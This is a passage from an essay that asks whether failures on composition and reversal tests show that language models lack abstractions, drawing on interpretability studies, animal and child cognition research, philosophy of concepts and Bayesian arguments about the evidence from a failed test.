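3. It reads off the colours for 3, 1, 3, which gives BLUE RED BLUE.

Tang and colleagues tested this account by swapping the position information for the two words in the question. As they had predicted, the head that selects the output shifted its attention to the wrong colour, and accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent. Shuffling positions at random did not have this systematic effect. Accuracy did not fall further because other heads partly performed the same function. Tang and colleagues also found a similar circuit in a second network with a different design, which handled functions with up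 to five arguments.

Probes could not identify the function in use from any of the internal states tested. The network seems to have no general representation of "S" as a function that it could look up later. Instead, it takes the pattern from the example and applies it by position. The positions are an abstraction by the minimal definition, because the network uses the same ones whatever the colours are, including for functions it has just encountered.

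The abstraction did not extend to a new word order. Accuracy fell to chance when the function word was moved from the middle to the front, so that "A S B" became "S A B". The function word had always been second in training, so nothing required the network to learn to recognise it elsewhere. In a behavioural test that used only the new order, researchers would have seen no evidence of the general procedure that the network used in the old one.

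### Composition and analogy in one network

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied composition and analogy in the same networks. The training data describe two groups of items whose members are related in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that in one family Mark is the father of Paul and Paul is the father of Peter, while in another Karl is the father of Otto and Otto is the father of Fritz. The data contain three kinds of facts.

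- An atomic fact (x, r, y) states that x bears relation r to y, as in (Mark, father of, Paul).
- A compositional fact (x, r₁, r₂, z) joins two atomic facts, (x, r₁, y) and (y, r₂, z), without naming the middle item y. An example is (Mark, father of, father of, Peter).
- An analogical fact (x, f, F(x)) matches an item to its counterpart in the other group, as in (Paul, f, Otto). F is a one-to-one mapping that preserves relations, so F(x) bears the same relation to F(y) as x does to y. The token f simply asks for the counterpart.

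The researchers withheld some compositional and analogical facts from training and tested whether the networks could complete them. The networks memorised the training facts first, then succeeded at composition, and finally at analogy. Composition and analogy also responded differently to changes in the network and its training.

| Change | Composition | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network | Improved | Rare at width 64, more likely at 128 and 256, harder at 512 |
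| More layers | Improved | Got worse |
| Very strong weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero | Still appeared | Did not appear |
| Many atomic facts removed | Stayed robust | Failed |

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a larger network has more ways to fit the training facts without organising them as analogy requires. They acknowledge that other training settings might favour analogy in larger networks.

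The early success at composition may not have required joining two facts. In the standard set-up, each group has ten items, and the relations among them are drawn at random from 10,000 labels. Ten items form only 90 ordered pairs, so a label rarely applies to more than one pair in a group. The last label in a compositional question is therefore almost enough to identify the answer within the group. This would help explain why a single-layer network could succeed so early, whereas Wang and colleagues' transformers learned to compose only through grokking.

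The evidence for analogy is also limited. When a group has ten items, withholding a tenth of the correspondences leaves only one to test in each run, and the standard results are averages over three runs. Analogy did not emerge with only 100 labels, and with 1,000, some networks learned it and later lost it.

The proposed mechanism is simple enough to show with coordinates. Each item has an embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the network. After training, the embeddings of the two families might look like this:

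| First family | Embedding | Second family | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | (0, 0) | Karl | (2, 1) |
| Paul | (1, 0) | Otto | (3, 1) |
| Peter | (1, 1) | Fritz | (3, 2) |

The two families' vectors form the same shape in different places, so adding (2, 1) to any member of the first family gives the counterpart in the second. If f has the vector (2, 1), the network can find Paul's counterpart, Otto, by adding f's vector to Paul's: (1, 0) + (2, 1) = (3, 1). Attention brings Paul's vector to the position of f, and the network adds the two.

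To measure the alignment of the embeddings, Minegishi and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the embedding of item i, and A_ij is 1 if items i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when counterparts are close together. It had fallen substantially before the networks succeeded at analogy. Low energy does not mean that the same step leads from every item to its counterpart, so they also measured how closely the step from each item to its counterpart pointed in the direction of f. This similarity rose along with accuracy on analogies, and so did the attention from f to the item. In a four-layer network that did badly at analogy, the two groups were not aligned.

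These measurements fit the explanation well, but they are correlations. Minegishi and colleagues did not report changing f or the embeddings to see whether the network would output a different counterpart.

They looked for the same signs in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the prompt, item 1 had relation a to item 2 and relation b to item 3, while item 6 had relation a to item 4 and relation b to item 7. The prompt stated that item 1 corresponded to item 6 and asked what corresponded to item 3. The answer is item 7, because item 6 has the same relation to it as item 1 has to item 3. In the later layers, the states of corresponding items moved closer together as the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models showed a similar pattern.

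Here too the evidence is correlational, and success depended on the notation. The smaller Gemma model gave the right answer a probability of 74 per cent with the original prompt, in which each number followed the letter "e" inside angle brackets. Without the letter and the brackets, the probability was 9 per cent, and the model gave 6 a higher probability. A model could also get the right answer by copying whatever else followed "b" in the prompt, which would still use the relation but would not require a representation of how the two groups correspond.

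### One relation in different kinds of question

A general representation of "opposite" should be the same whether a question asks for a word or offers multiple choices, and whether it is in English or French. In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues described function vectors, which seemed to be such representations. A function vector is the sum of the outputs that a few attention heads produce while a model works on a task from examples in its prompt. Adding it to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model do the same task there.

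In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested how general these vectors are in four Llama and Qwen models. They used seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and causes, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. To find the attention heads that affected the answers, they gave a model examples that did not follow the relation, such as "house" paired with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". They then patched in each head's average output from examples that did follow it, such as "hot" paired with "cold", and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

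The resulting function vectors depended heavily on the format. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. Opiełka and colleagues therefore also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats, and called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. These heads were almost entirely different from the ones used for function vectors, and the top five of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models.

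They then tested both kinds of vector with prompts that mixed English opposites with translations into French. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and the opposite, "sweet", 2 per cent. The table shows which output gained most when they added an "opposite" vector from each format.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
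| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | Start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

In this single example, the function vectors transferred the language or layout along with the relation, whereas the concept vectors consistently favoured "sweet". More generally, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats.

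Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores. This need not conflict with the finding above, because they varied the words but kept the format of the problems fixed. A state can be general across words without being general across formats. Similarly, the positions in Tang and colleagues' network were general across colours but worked only with the function word in the middle.

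### When representations and answers disagree

A model can have an internal abstraction and still answer incorrectly. Biran and colleagues corrected some failures on two-hop questions by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one. Such failures are evidence that the model combines relations unreliably, but weak evidence that it lacks the relations in the question.

A successful probe is not enough, though, to credit a model with an abstraction, because the minimal definition requires that the system can apply the state to new instances. If a state never affects any answer, the model has the information only in the way the toy memory has Paul's left-handedness. A powerful probe can even compute a property from the words in the prompt, in which case its success is weak evidence that the model represented the property.

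Patching did not identify the attention heads behind the concept vectors as important for the models' normal answers, even when the researchers patched between formats. But adding the vectors changed the answers in sensible ways, so later layers can use them. The models therefore have a fairly general representation of "opposite" that can influence their output, though these results don't show that they rely on it when they answer correctly. The format-dependent function vectors seem to contribute more to correct answers.

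Failing to find a representation is also inconclusive. Tang and colleagues' probes could detect only linearly encoded information, and a network may implement a rule through the way its parts work together, without any single state representing it. Their network applied new functions correctly without a detectable state for each function. By the minimal definition, it had an abstraction of position but probably not of the functions. If reliably applying a function to new arguments is enough for abstraction, it had both.

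## The same tests in people and animals

Long before anyone tested language models, psychologists tested whether children and animals could reverse and combine what they knew. The results are a check on the critics' argument, because if failing a test is evidence that models lack abstraction, people should be able to pass it.

### Piaget's criterion

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget included something close to the argument's first premise in his theory of child development. He called a mental action an operation only if the child could undo it in thought and combine it with other operations. Adding is an operation because subtracting undoes it and adding two and then three is the same as adding five. Relations have their own kind of reversal. A child who understands "longer than" knows that if stick A is longer than stick B, then B is shorter than A. If B is also longer than C, the child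 can work out that A is longer than C.

In the 1920s Piaget asked children how many brothers they had, and then how many brothers one of those brothers had. Young children often forgot to count themselves, so a boy with one brother might say that his brother had none. In another test, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one. Children under about seven usually say that there is now more water. Older children say that the amount is the same, and often add that you could pour it back. Some children expect that the water would return to its old level but still say that the narrow glass holds more, so Piaget looked for more than that expectation.

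Developmental psychologists kept many of Piaget's tasks but largely gave up his criterion. In 1971 Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso taught children the relative lengths of neighbouring sticks in a series of five and made sure they remembered what they had learned. Even four-year-olds could then usually compare two sticks they had not seen together, which suggests that children in earlier studies had forgotten the facts they needed. Critics replied that the children might have pictured all five sticks in a row and read off the answer without combining separate facts. A few years later, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson asked children whether the number of counters in a row had changed after the row was disturbed. Far more children said it was unchanged when a "naughty" teddy bear moved the counters than when the experimenter did. An adult who rearranges things and repeats the question may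 seem to be hinting that the answer has changed.

Children also pass tests of the same reasoning at different ages, such as earlier with number than with weight. That is hard to reconcile with a single general system of reversible operations, and few developmental psychologists now treat reversibility as a condition for having a concept. The critics' first premise was therefore once a theory of human thought, and it lost support partly because children failed the tests for reasons unrelated to the concept.

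### Stimulus equivalence

Murray Sidman, an American behavioural psychologist, gave the two tests a form that suits subjects who cannot talk. In matching to sample, the subject sees one item, the sample, and then chooses between others. The experimenter rewards the choice of B1 after A1 and of B2 after A2, and later teaches B→C in the same way. Sidman and Tailby (1982), in *Conditional discrimination vs. matching to sample*, asked whether such training produces only rules of the form "if A1, then B1" or makes the items equivalent members of a class. Equivalence requires three properties:

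- reflexivity, matching each item to itself;
- symmetry, choosing A when B is the sample;
- transitivity, choosing C when A is the sample.

Symmetry is an inversion test and transitivity is a composition test. A subject that goes from C to A has to do both.

The method grew out of teaching a young man with intellectual disabilities to read. *Is Reference a Relation of Equivalence or Sameness?* describes how he learned to match 20 spoken words to pictures and the same 20 spoken words to printed words. He could then match the pictures to the printed words and the printed words to the pictures, 40 relations that nobody had taught him. To get from a picture to a printed word, he had to go backwards from the picture to the spoken word, then forwards from the spoken word to the printed one.

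Sidman, Rauzin and colleagues (1982) gave the symmetry test to rhesus monkeys, baboons and children in *A Search for Symmetry in the Conditional Discriminations*. For example, a monkey that had learned to choose a vertical line after seeing green was then shown the vertical line and had to choose between green and red. Most of the children passed with very little training. None of the five monkeys and baboons did better than chance, although the researchers had familiarised them with each item both as the one shown first and as a choice. Sidman and colleagues left open whether the animals lacked the ability or only the right experience.

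This test requires less knowledge than reversing "mother of", because "goes with" is its own inverse and the subject doesn't need to know a separate inverse relation. But it also requires the subject to go beyond what follows logically from the training. Even if green is always followed by a reward for choosing the vertical line, the vertical line may not be followed by a reward for choosing green. A monkey that doesn't reverse the pair has therefore made no mistake in reasoning, whereas anyone who knows that Paul is Peter's father and denies that Peter is Paul's child has contradicted themselves.

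### Rio and the pigeons

The first convincing success came from a seven-year-old sea lion called Rio. Schusterman and Kastak (1993), in *A California Sea Lion (Zalophus Californianus) is Capable of Forming Equivalence Relations*, taught her to match shapes in 30 sets of three. In one set, a crab went with a tulip and the tulip with a radio. They counted only her first response to each new combination, before any reward could teach her the answer. The last column of the table gives the probability of scoring at least as well by picking at random between two shapes.

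| Test | Right on first trial | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, B→A | 8 of 12 | 19% |
| Symmetry, C→B | 11 of 12 | 0.3% |
| Transitivity, A→C | 11 of 12 | 0.3% |
| Both together, C→A | 16 of 18 | 0.07% |

Rio failed the first test. Schusterman and Kastak then trained her on the reversed pairs she had missed, and after that she reversed new pairs without training. Similarly, the small networks learned to compose new words only after practice with many other invented languages. Schusterman and Kastak concluded that equivalence does not depend on language and may be a prerequisite for it.

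Success on tests of symmetry remained rare. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) cites two reviews covering 40 animal studies, of which only seven gave clear positive results without an obvious alternative explanation. Two of the seven used sea lions, five used pigeons and none used primates. All seven gave the animals some extra training beyond A→B. Composition seems to have been easier for some species. In 1985 Michael D'Amato and colleagues reported transitivity in capuchin monkeys, but only two of six showed signs of symmetry on a first test, and only one of those two did so again on a second. Even that one may have been responding to a visual resemblance between two items.

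Pigeons often pass the reversal test if they also learn to match each picture to itself. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025) describes Peter Urcuioli's explanation that a pigeon may treat the same picture as two different things depending on whether it comes first or second. Matching the picture to itself would connect them. Researchers have proposed a similar explanation for language models, which may represent a name differently when they read it than when they have to produce it. Ma and colleagues improved reversal in models by adding sentences of the form "A is A". The resemblance suggests that a subject can fail to reverse a pair because it doesn't recognise the items in their new positions, regardless of what it understands about the relation. It doesn't prove a shared mechanism, and identity training doesn't reliably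 help pigeons when they have to choose between two pictures shown side by side.

Chartier and Fagot looked for weaker traces of symmetry in 20 baboons, which needed about 2,500 trials on average to learn their first two pairs. When the researchers reversed the order, the baboons were right 54 per cent of the time at first, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They then relearned the reversed pairs somewhat faster if the partners stayed the same than if the researchers had swapped them, a difference that would not have shown up under an ordinary pass mark.

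### Surprise without questions

An animal might also know the reversed pair but fail to show it because the task confuses or bores it. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, therefore looked for signs of surprise instead of asking for answers. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

In the first experiment, 31 people and two macaques learned four pairs, each consisting of an object and a nonsense word. Two of the pairs always began with the object and two with the word, so neither order was unusual in itself. People watched a three-minute video on each of three days. In the scanner, 70 per cent of the trials repeated the pairs as taught. Another 10 per cent kept the order but gave an item the wrong partner. The remaining 20 per cent reversed the order, half with the right partner and half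 with a wrong one. If a brain responds more strongly to wrong partners than to right ones even in the reversed order, it has learned a connection between the items that also holds in reverse.

In humans, wrong partners produced a surprise response in both orders, across a wide network of frontal, parietal and temporal areas that extended well beyond the language areas. The macaques showed no surprise response in either order after three days. After two more weeks and about 960 further presentations of each pair, wrong partners produced a stronger response than correct ones in the monkeys' visual areas and in one auditory area, but only in the order the monkeys had learned.

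The nonsense words might have been a poor choice for monkeys, so a second experiment used abstract shapes instead and tied some of the objects to larger rewards. Three macaques, one of them from the first experiment, now learned the pairs within three days. Again, the monkeys showed surprise only in the trained order, and people showed it in both orders.

Van Kerkoerle and colleagues say that the human brain "fully and spontaneously" reverses the pairs. "Fully" is too strong, because failing to find a difference between the two orders does not show that none exists. In the second experiment, people also rated the reversed pairs as slightly less familiar than the trained ones, though far more familiar than wrong pairs they had seen equally rarely. The comparison between species is less secure, because it rests on four monkeys and on people with a lifetime of practice with words and symbols.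 Practice may not be the whole explanation, though. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, infants of four to five months learned that words with one syllable pattern preceded a picture of a fish and words with another preceded a picture of a lion. Their brain responses also indicated surprise at wrong pairs in both orders.

A test of surprise is easier than a test of recall because both items have appeared by the time surprise can be detected. Someone who learned "toy, then word" and now hears the word first can wait for the toy, recall its word in the trained direction and notice whether that matches the word they heard. The monkeys apparently did not do this either, so the difference between the species may be real, but human surprise does not prove that people formed a link from the word to the toy.

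### How well people recall pairs backwards

Nearly all of the human evidence for symmetry once had a similar weakness. In a review of 37 studies, Chartier and Fagot objected that most had shown both items on the screen at once or had used instructions that suggested a two-way relation. Navarro and Wasserman responded with a task in which reversing a pair leads to mistakes. For example, participants might learn to choose pattern 5 after object 5, but object 8 after pattern 5. Anyone who automatically reversed the first pair would be tempted to choose object 5 after pattern 5. People showed clear signs of this temptation, even with a one-second delay between the sample and the choices, but four pigeons in an earlier version of the task did not.

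The evidence on recall itself goes back to experiments in which people memorised lists of word pairs. Given the second word of a pair, they could often produce the first, though sometimes less often than in the trained direction. Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that the association itself is equally strong both ways. They thought backward recall suffers when the first word is harder to bring to mind at all, because learners have practised saying only the second. When they made both words equally available, the difference disappeared. Other researchers disputed this, and equal averages don't show whether a person stores one two-way link or two separate ones. If people recall 60 per cent of pairs in each direction, they would recall only 36 per cent in both directions if the two links were independent, but could recall up to 60 per cent with a single link. Michael Kahana found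 in 2002 that success in one direction strongly predicted success in the other. This is evidence for a single link, although two links formed in the same moment of attention could also succeed and fail together.

Models show a similar effect to availability. After fine-tuning, Gemini tended to produce names that had been completions in its training sentences, much as a learner finds it easier to produce words they have practised saying. But Coda-Forno and colleagues' models most likely stored the two directions separately, whereas Kahana's result is evidence against separate storage in people.

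Other material is harder for people to reverse. Learners of a foreign language usually understand more words than they can produce, so a student who can translate a word into English may be unable to recall it when given the English. The alphabet is an extreme case. Most adults can recite it easily but struggle to say it backwards, and to name the letter before "q" they may have to start a few letters earlier and recite forwards. Nobody concludes from this that they don't understand "before", since they could read the alphabet from right to left if it were written out in front of them.

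### The reply to critics of language models

Soon after the reversal curse became known, people in online discussions raised these human failures with critics. One critic claimed that people reverse a new fact at once. Someone who memorised definitions with flashcards replied that practising from term to definition had left them very bad at going from definition to term. The critic agreed that mastery takes practice but maintained that a person who learns a new definition has some idea straight away of where to use it. The flashcard user later guessed that about 20 per cent of the Greek letters they had memorised in one direction had carried over to the other.

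Another person replied using the critics' own example. With the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in front of them, they could answer in either direction, but they expected that in a month the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" alone would mean nothing to them. Evans found the same contrast between memory and context in models.

Experiments on word pairs suggest that these anecdotes make people look worse at reversal than they are. People typically recall a good share of pairs backwards, whereas Berglund and colleagues found no sign of even a weak backward link in their models. The reply that people fail too is even weaker for some other tests. For example, people solved analogies in shuffled alphabets about as well as in the ordinary one.

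People can also recover an answer they fail to recall at first, while a model that must answer immediately cannot. Someone who cannot say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer is may recognise the answer when they hear "Tom Cruise", or may run through actors whose mothers they can name until one fits. Both methods use the fact only in the direction they learned it, then apply their understanding of what a mother is. A model that can write out its reasoning could try the same search. A fair comparison would therefore give people and models the same choice of names, without restating the fact, and let both reason before answering.

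People's better backward recall may depend little on reasoning about relations. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that it could come from replay, in which the brain repeats a recent sequence of activity, sometimes in reverse order. Other animals have replay too, but Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that in people it extends to the brain areas that handle symbols. If that is right, people can reverse pairs for much the same reason as a model trained on text in both orders, and their advantage on this test comes from how they store facts.

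## Whether failing a test shows that an abstraction is absent

People fail some tests of composition and inversion, and nobody concludes that they have no concepts. Whether a critic can conclude this about language models depends on how one reads the argument's first premise, that a system with an abstraction of a relation can combine it with other relations and apply it in reverse. If these abilities are part of what it means to have an abstraction, a system that lacks them doesn't have one. If the premise instead describes how systems with abstractions usually behave, a failure is only evidence of absence, and possibly weak evidence.

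### Recombination as part of having a concept

The best-known argument for the claim about meaning is the Generality Constraint, which Gareth Evans set out in 1982. He held that someone who thinks that John is happy uses two abilities, thinking of John and knowing what it is for something to be happy. If they can also think of Harry, they have what they need to think that Harry is happy. In general, anyone who can think that a is F must be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, for every b they can think about. A creature that could think of John as happy but could not think of Harry as happy would not have the concept of happiness.

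*Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) notes that some forms of the constraint are equivalent to systematicity. But Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory must explain, whereas Evans treated generality as a condition for having concepts.

Philosophers disagree about how far Evans's generality constraint extends. Evans exempted combinations that mix categories, such as "Caesar is a prime number". Elisabeth Camp rejected this exemption in 2004, arguing that such sentences express thoughts, since people draw inferences from them and use those inferences to understand metaphors. In 2009, however, she required only that a thinker be able to entertain many of the possible recombinations, and to do so when the things they are thinking about are not in front of them. *The generality of particular thought* also rejects a strong version of the constraint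 in favor of a weaker one. If many recombinations are enough, failure on one cannot show that a concept is absent, although failure on nearly all of them still could.

Even the strong version of Evans's Generality Constraint covers less than the critics need, because it concerns which thoughts someone can entertain, not whether they know those thoughts are true. A person who cannot say where Russ's spouse was born may still understand the question. Tests such as SCAN and COGS, in which a model has to translate a new sentence, are fairly close to what Evans had in mind. But a two-hop question also requires the model to retrieve two facts and join them, and retrieval is not part of the constraint.

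A comparable argument for inversion is harder to find. Even if a relation and its inverse are the same relation, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 1985, someone might grasp one without grasping the other. People can think of one thing in two ways without connecting them, as ancient astronomers did when they took the morning star and the evening star for different bodies.

Arithmetic provides a clearer counterexample. Most people who understand multiplication can't say offhand which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633, but they understand the question and could check the answer, 89 × 97, in a minute. So having the concept of a relation might require understanding the inverse question, but it can't require being able to answer it, which is what models with the reversal curse fail to do.

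Under the minimal definition of abstraction, a state is not an abstraction if the system could not apply it to a new instance under any conditions. A test samples only some instances and conditions, so critics can cite a failure as evidence that an abstraction is absent, but not as proof.

### Competence, performance and fair comparisons

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance famous in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the two terms without assuming a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a competent student who is very nervous may perform badly. *Second-Order Systematicity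 of Associative Learning* gives the extreme case of someone who still has the ability to read even though their view of the page is blocked.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines that approach human accuracy but make strange mistakes. He asked when such mistakes reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial. For example, an image classifier might change its answer after an alteration too fine for people to see. People would keep the same answer, but this would reflect the limits of their eyesight more than their concepts.

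Comparisons between people and models can also be unfair because the people get more help. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues on sentences like "The dog that the boys near the car like barks", in which "like" must agree with "boys" and "barks" with "dog". People did better than language models on the difficult sentences, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people had seen.

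Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", because it ignores other factors that can cause failure. One such factor is an extra demand unrelated to the ability under test. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". One asks the model which sentence is better, and the other measures which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, since a model can follow grammar without being able to discuss it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right continuation a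 higher probability.

A model's performance can also depend on how much computation it can do before it answers. Chain of thought is the familiar way to increase this, but Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can do so without writing anything, by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few passes it preferred "jars", and after more passes it preferred "glow sticks". The weights and the question were the same throughout, so the early answer was poor evidence about what the model could work out.

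A test's notation can also contribute to a model's failure. Millière and Buckner report work that traced much of transformers' failure on the structural tests in COGS to accidental features of the logical forms, such as a correlation between a structure and its position in the sentence. When researchers adjusted the training data to remove these features without changing any meanings, transformers did significantly better.

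Researchers often make allowances for people that they do not make for machines. One version of this is scoring a machine against an inflated picture of human competence, which Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. An example is expecting a model to reverse every fact it has learned, when people sometimes fail to do so, though these lapses are no reason to dismiss the failure of a model that reverses none.

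### Excuses that can fail

Critics reasonably reply that if every failure can be excused, nothing could count against the claim that a model has an ability. The definition of competence makes failures easy to excuse, because "ideal conditions" could be stretched to include almost any help, even putting the answer in the model's prompt.

Millière and Rathkopf limit when an extra demand can excuse a model's failure. The demand must be conceptually independent of the ability under test, and it must actually reduce performance. The cause of the failure should also lie in parts of the system other than those that produce its successes. If an excuse meets these conditions, we can expect the model to succeed once the demand is removed, provided that removing it does not also supply the ability that the test was meant to measure.

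Some language models have succeeded once the obstacle blamed for their failure was removed. Balesni and colleagues' models, for instance, answered two-hop questions once they could write down the middle item. The evidence that trouble with counting explains GPT-4's failures on shuffled alphabets is weaker, because the code that removed this obstacle also did part of the task. Stopping too early explained few of the errors that one of Lake and Baroni's networks made on long commands.

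Intervening on a model's activations is another way to check whether a failure means the abstraction is absent. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Millière and Buckner suggest testing whether the internal state that normally tracks grammatical number is set to "plural", then changing it to "singular". If the verb changes too, the model probably represented number but got it wrong in this case. If the model has no such state, the error would need a different explanation.

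### How much one failure shows

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how strong the evidence from a failure is. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that before the test the system is as likely to have the abstraction as to lack it, and that a system without it fails 99 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the test is awkward, so that a system with the abstraction still fails 80 per cent of the time. After a failure,

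P(absent | failed) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55

The failure raises the probability that the abstraction is absent from 50 to about 55 per cent. If a system with the abstraction would fail only 5 per cent of the time, that probability rises instead to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent.

| Failure rate of a system with the abstraction | Probability that it is absent, after a failure | Probability that it is present, after a pass |
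|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 99% |

The awkward test is therefore good evidence when a system passes it and very poor evidence when a system fails. (The last column depends on the assumption that a system without the abstraction hardly ever passes by a shortcut.)

Poor tests also do little to settle disagreements. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability that the abstraction is absent at 90 per cent and an enthusiast puts it at 10 per cent. A failure on the awkward test would raise these figures only to 92 and 12 per cent, whereas a failure on the better test would raise the enthusiast's to 69 per cent.

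More questions help only if the model can fail them for different reasons. Five independent failures on the awkward test would raise the probability that the abstraction is absent from 50 to 74 per cent. But if a model stores facts in one order, it may fail a thousand reversed questions for that one reason, and together those failures are little more evidence of absence than the first.

Nobody has measured the failure rates that the calculation needs, because that would require knowing independently which systems have the abstraction. Other evidence still indicates roughly where some tests belong. The reversal curse is probably close to the first row, because word order alone makes facts in the weights hard to reverse, whatever a model understands about the relation. Reversing a fact stated in the prompt belongs closer to the second row. Failing that test would be serious evidence that the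 model lacked the relation, but models usually pass it.

### Tests designed for people

An exam covers only a tiny part of a subject, but a good score is reasonable evidence that a student understands the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can detect the mistake with one or two questions.

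To state this formally, they take all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples, and call any way of sorting them into valid and invalid an interpretation. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

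Only a person who has understood the concept could answer every question in S correctly. But a language model may interpret the concept in a way that lies outside F_h, the set of human interpretations, and so could answer all of S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the same name. They describe earlier tests of conceptual understanding, including Berglund and colleagues' work on reversal and Press and colleagues' on composition, as implicit tests for potemkin understanding.

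Their own benchmark used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use it. The models misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance (the paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means chance). They failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

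Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. In a second procedure, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and then graded its answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong by its own standard about a third of the time, close to the average for all the models. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the rate of such disagreements as a lower bound on misunderstanding. Since o3-mini was very consistent in the first procedure but did badly in the second, the second may partly measure something else, such as slips on difficult questions.

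The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people can also memorise a definition without being able to use it. The study had no human baseline, so we don't know how much people and models differ, although the post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues answer part of this objection. In a simulation, they required models to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly, which helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten more questions right. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

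More seriously, the framework does not allow for slips. It treats each wrong answer as part of the model's interpretation of the concept, so a single careless mistake makes f differ from f\*. By that standard, few people would count as understanding any concept. A person who knows what a sonnet is can still write a bad one and recognize that it is bad, though they should be able to write four lines that rhyme ABAB.

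The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, so its error rates are no guide to current systems. The point about validity doesn't depend on those rates, and it applies to failures as well as successes. A person who has just read a sentence thirty times and can't answer the reverse question has probably misunderstood the sentence, because people who understand a sentence can usually answer such a question. That inference relies on how people learn and remember. If critics discount a model's exam results because models may go wrong in ways people don't, they can't also assume that a model's failures mean what a person's would.

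### Partial, local and unreliable abstractions

Many results fit neither a system that has an abstraction nor one that lacks it. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a model gets seven out of ten new combinations right. A system that fails 5 per cent of the time would get exactly seven right in only about 1 per cent of such tests, and a system that fails 99 per cent of the time would practically never do so. The simplest explanation is that the model has something that works about 70 per cent of the time, though we can't tell from the score alone what it is.

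A model that fails a test may still have a partial abstraction, which supports some uses of a relation but not others. A student who can follow a proof by induction but can't construct one has a partial grasp of induction, and a model that recognises rhymes better than it produces them may similarly have a partial abstraction of rhyme.

A model that fails a test may still have a local abstraction, which works for every instance within some range and for nothing outside it. Tang and colleagues' network applied its rule to any colours, but only when the function word was in the middle. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* proposes a general explanation for failures of systematicity that would lead us to expect this. Learning a reusable component takes resources, and when a system has few related tasks, reusing the component may not save enough to make up for them. This would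 also fit Li and Webb's finding that networks with very small vocabularies managed without a general rule.

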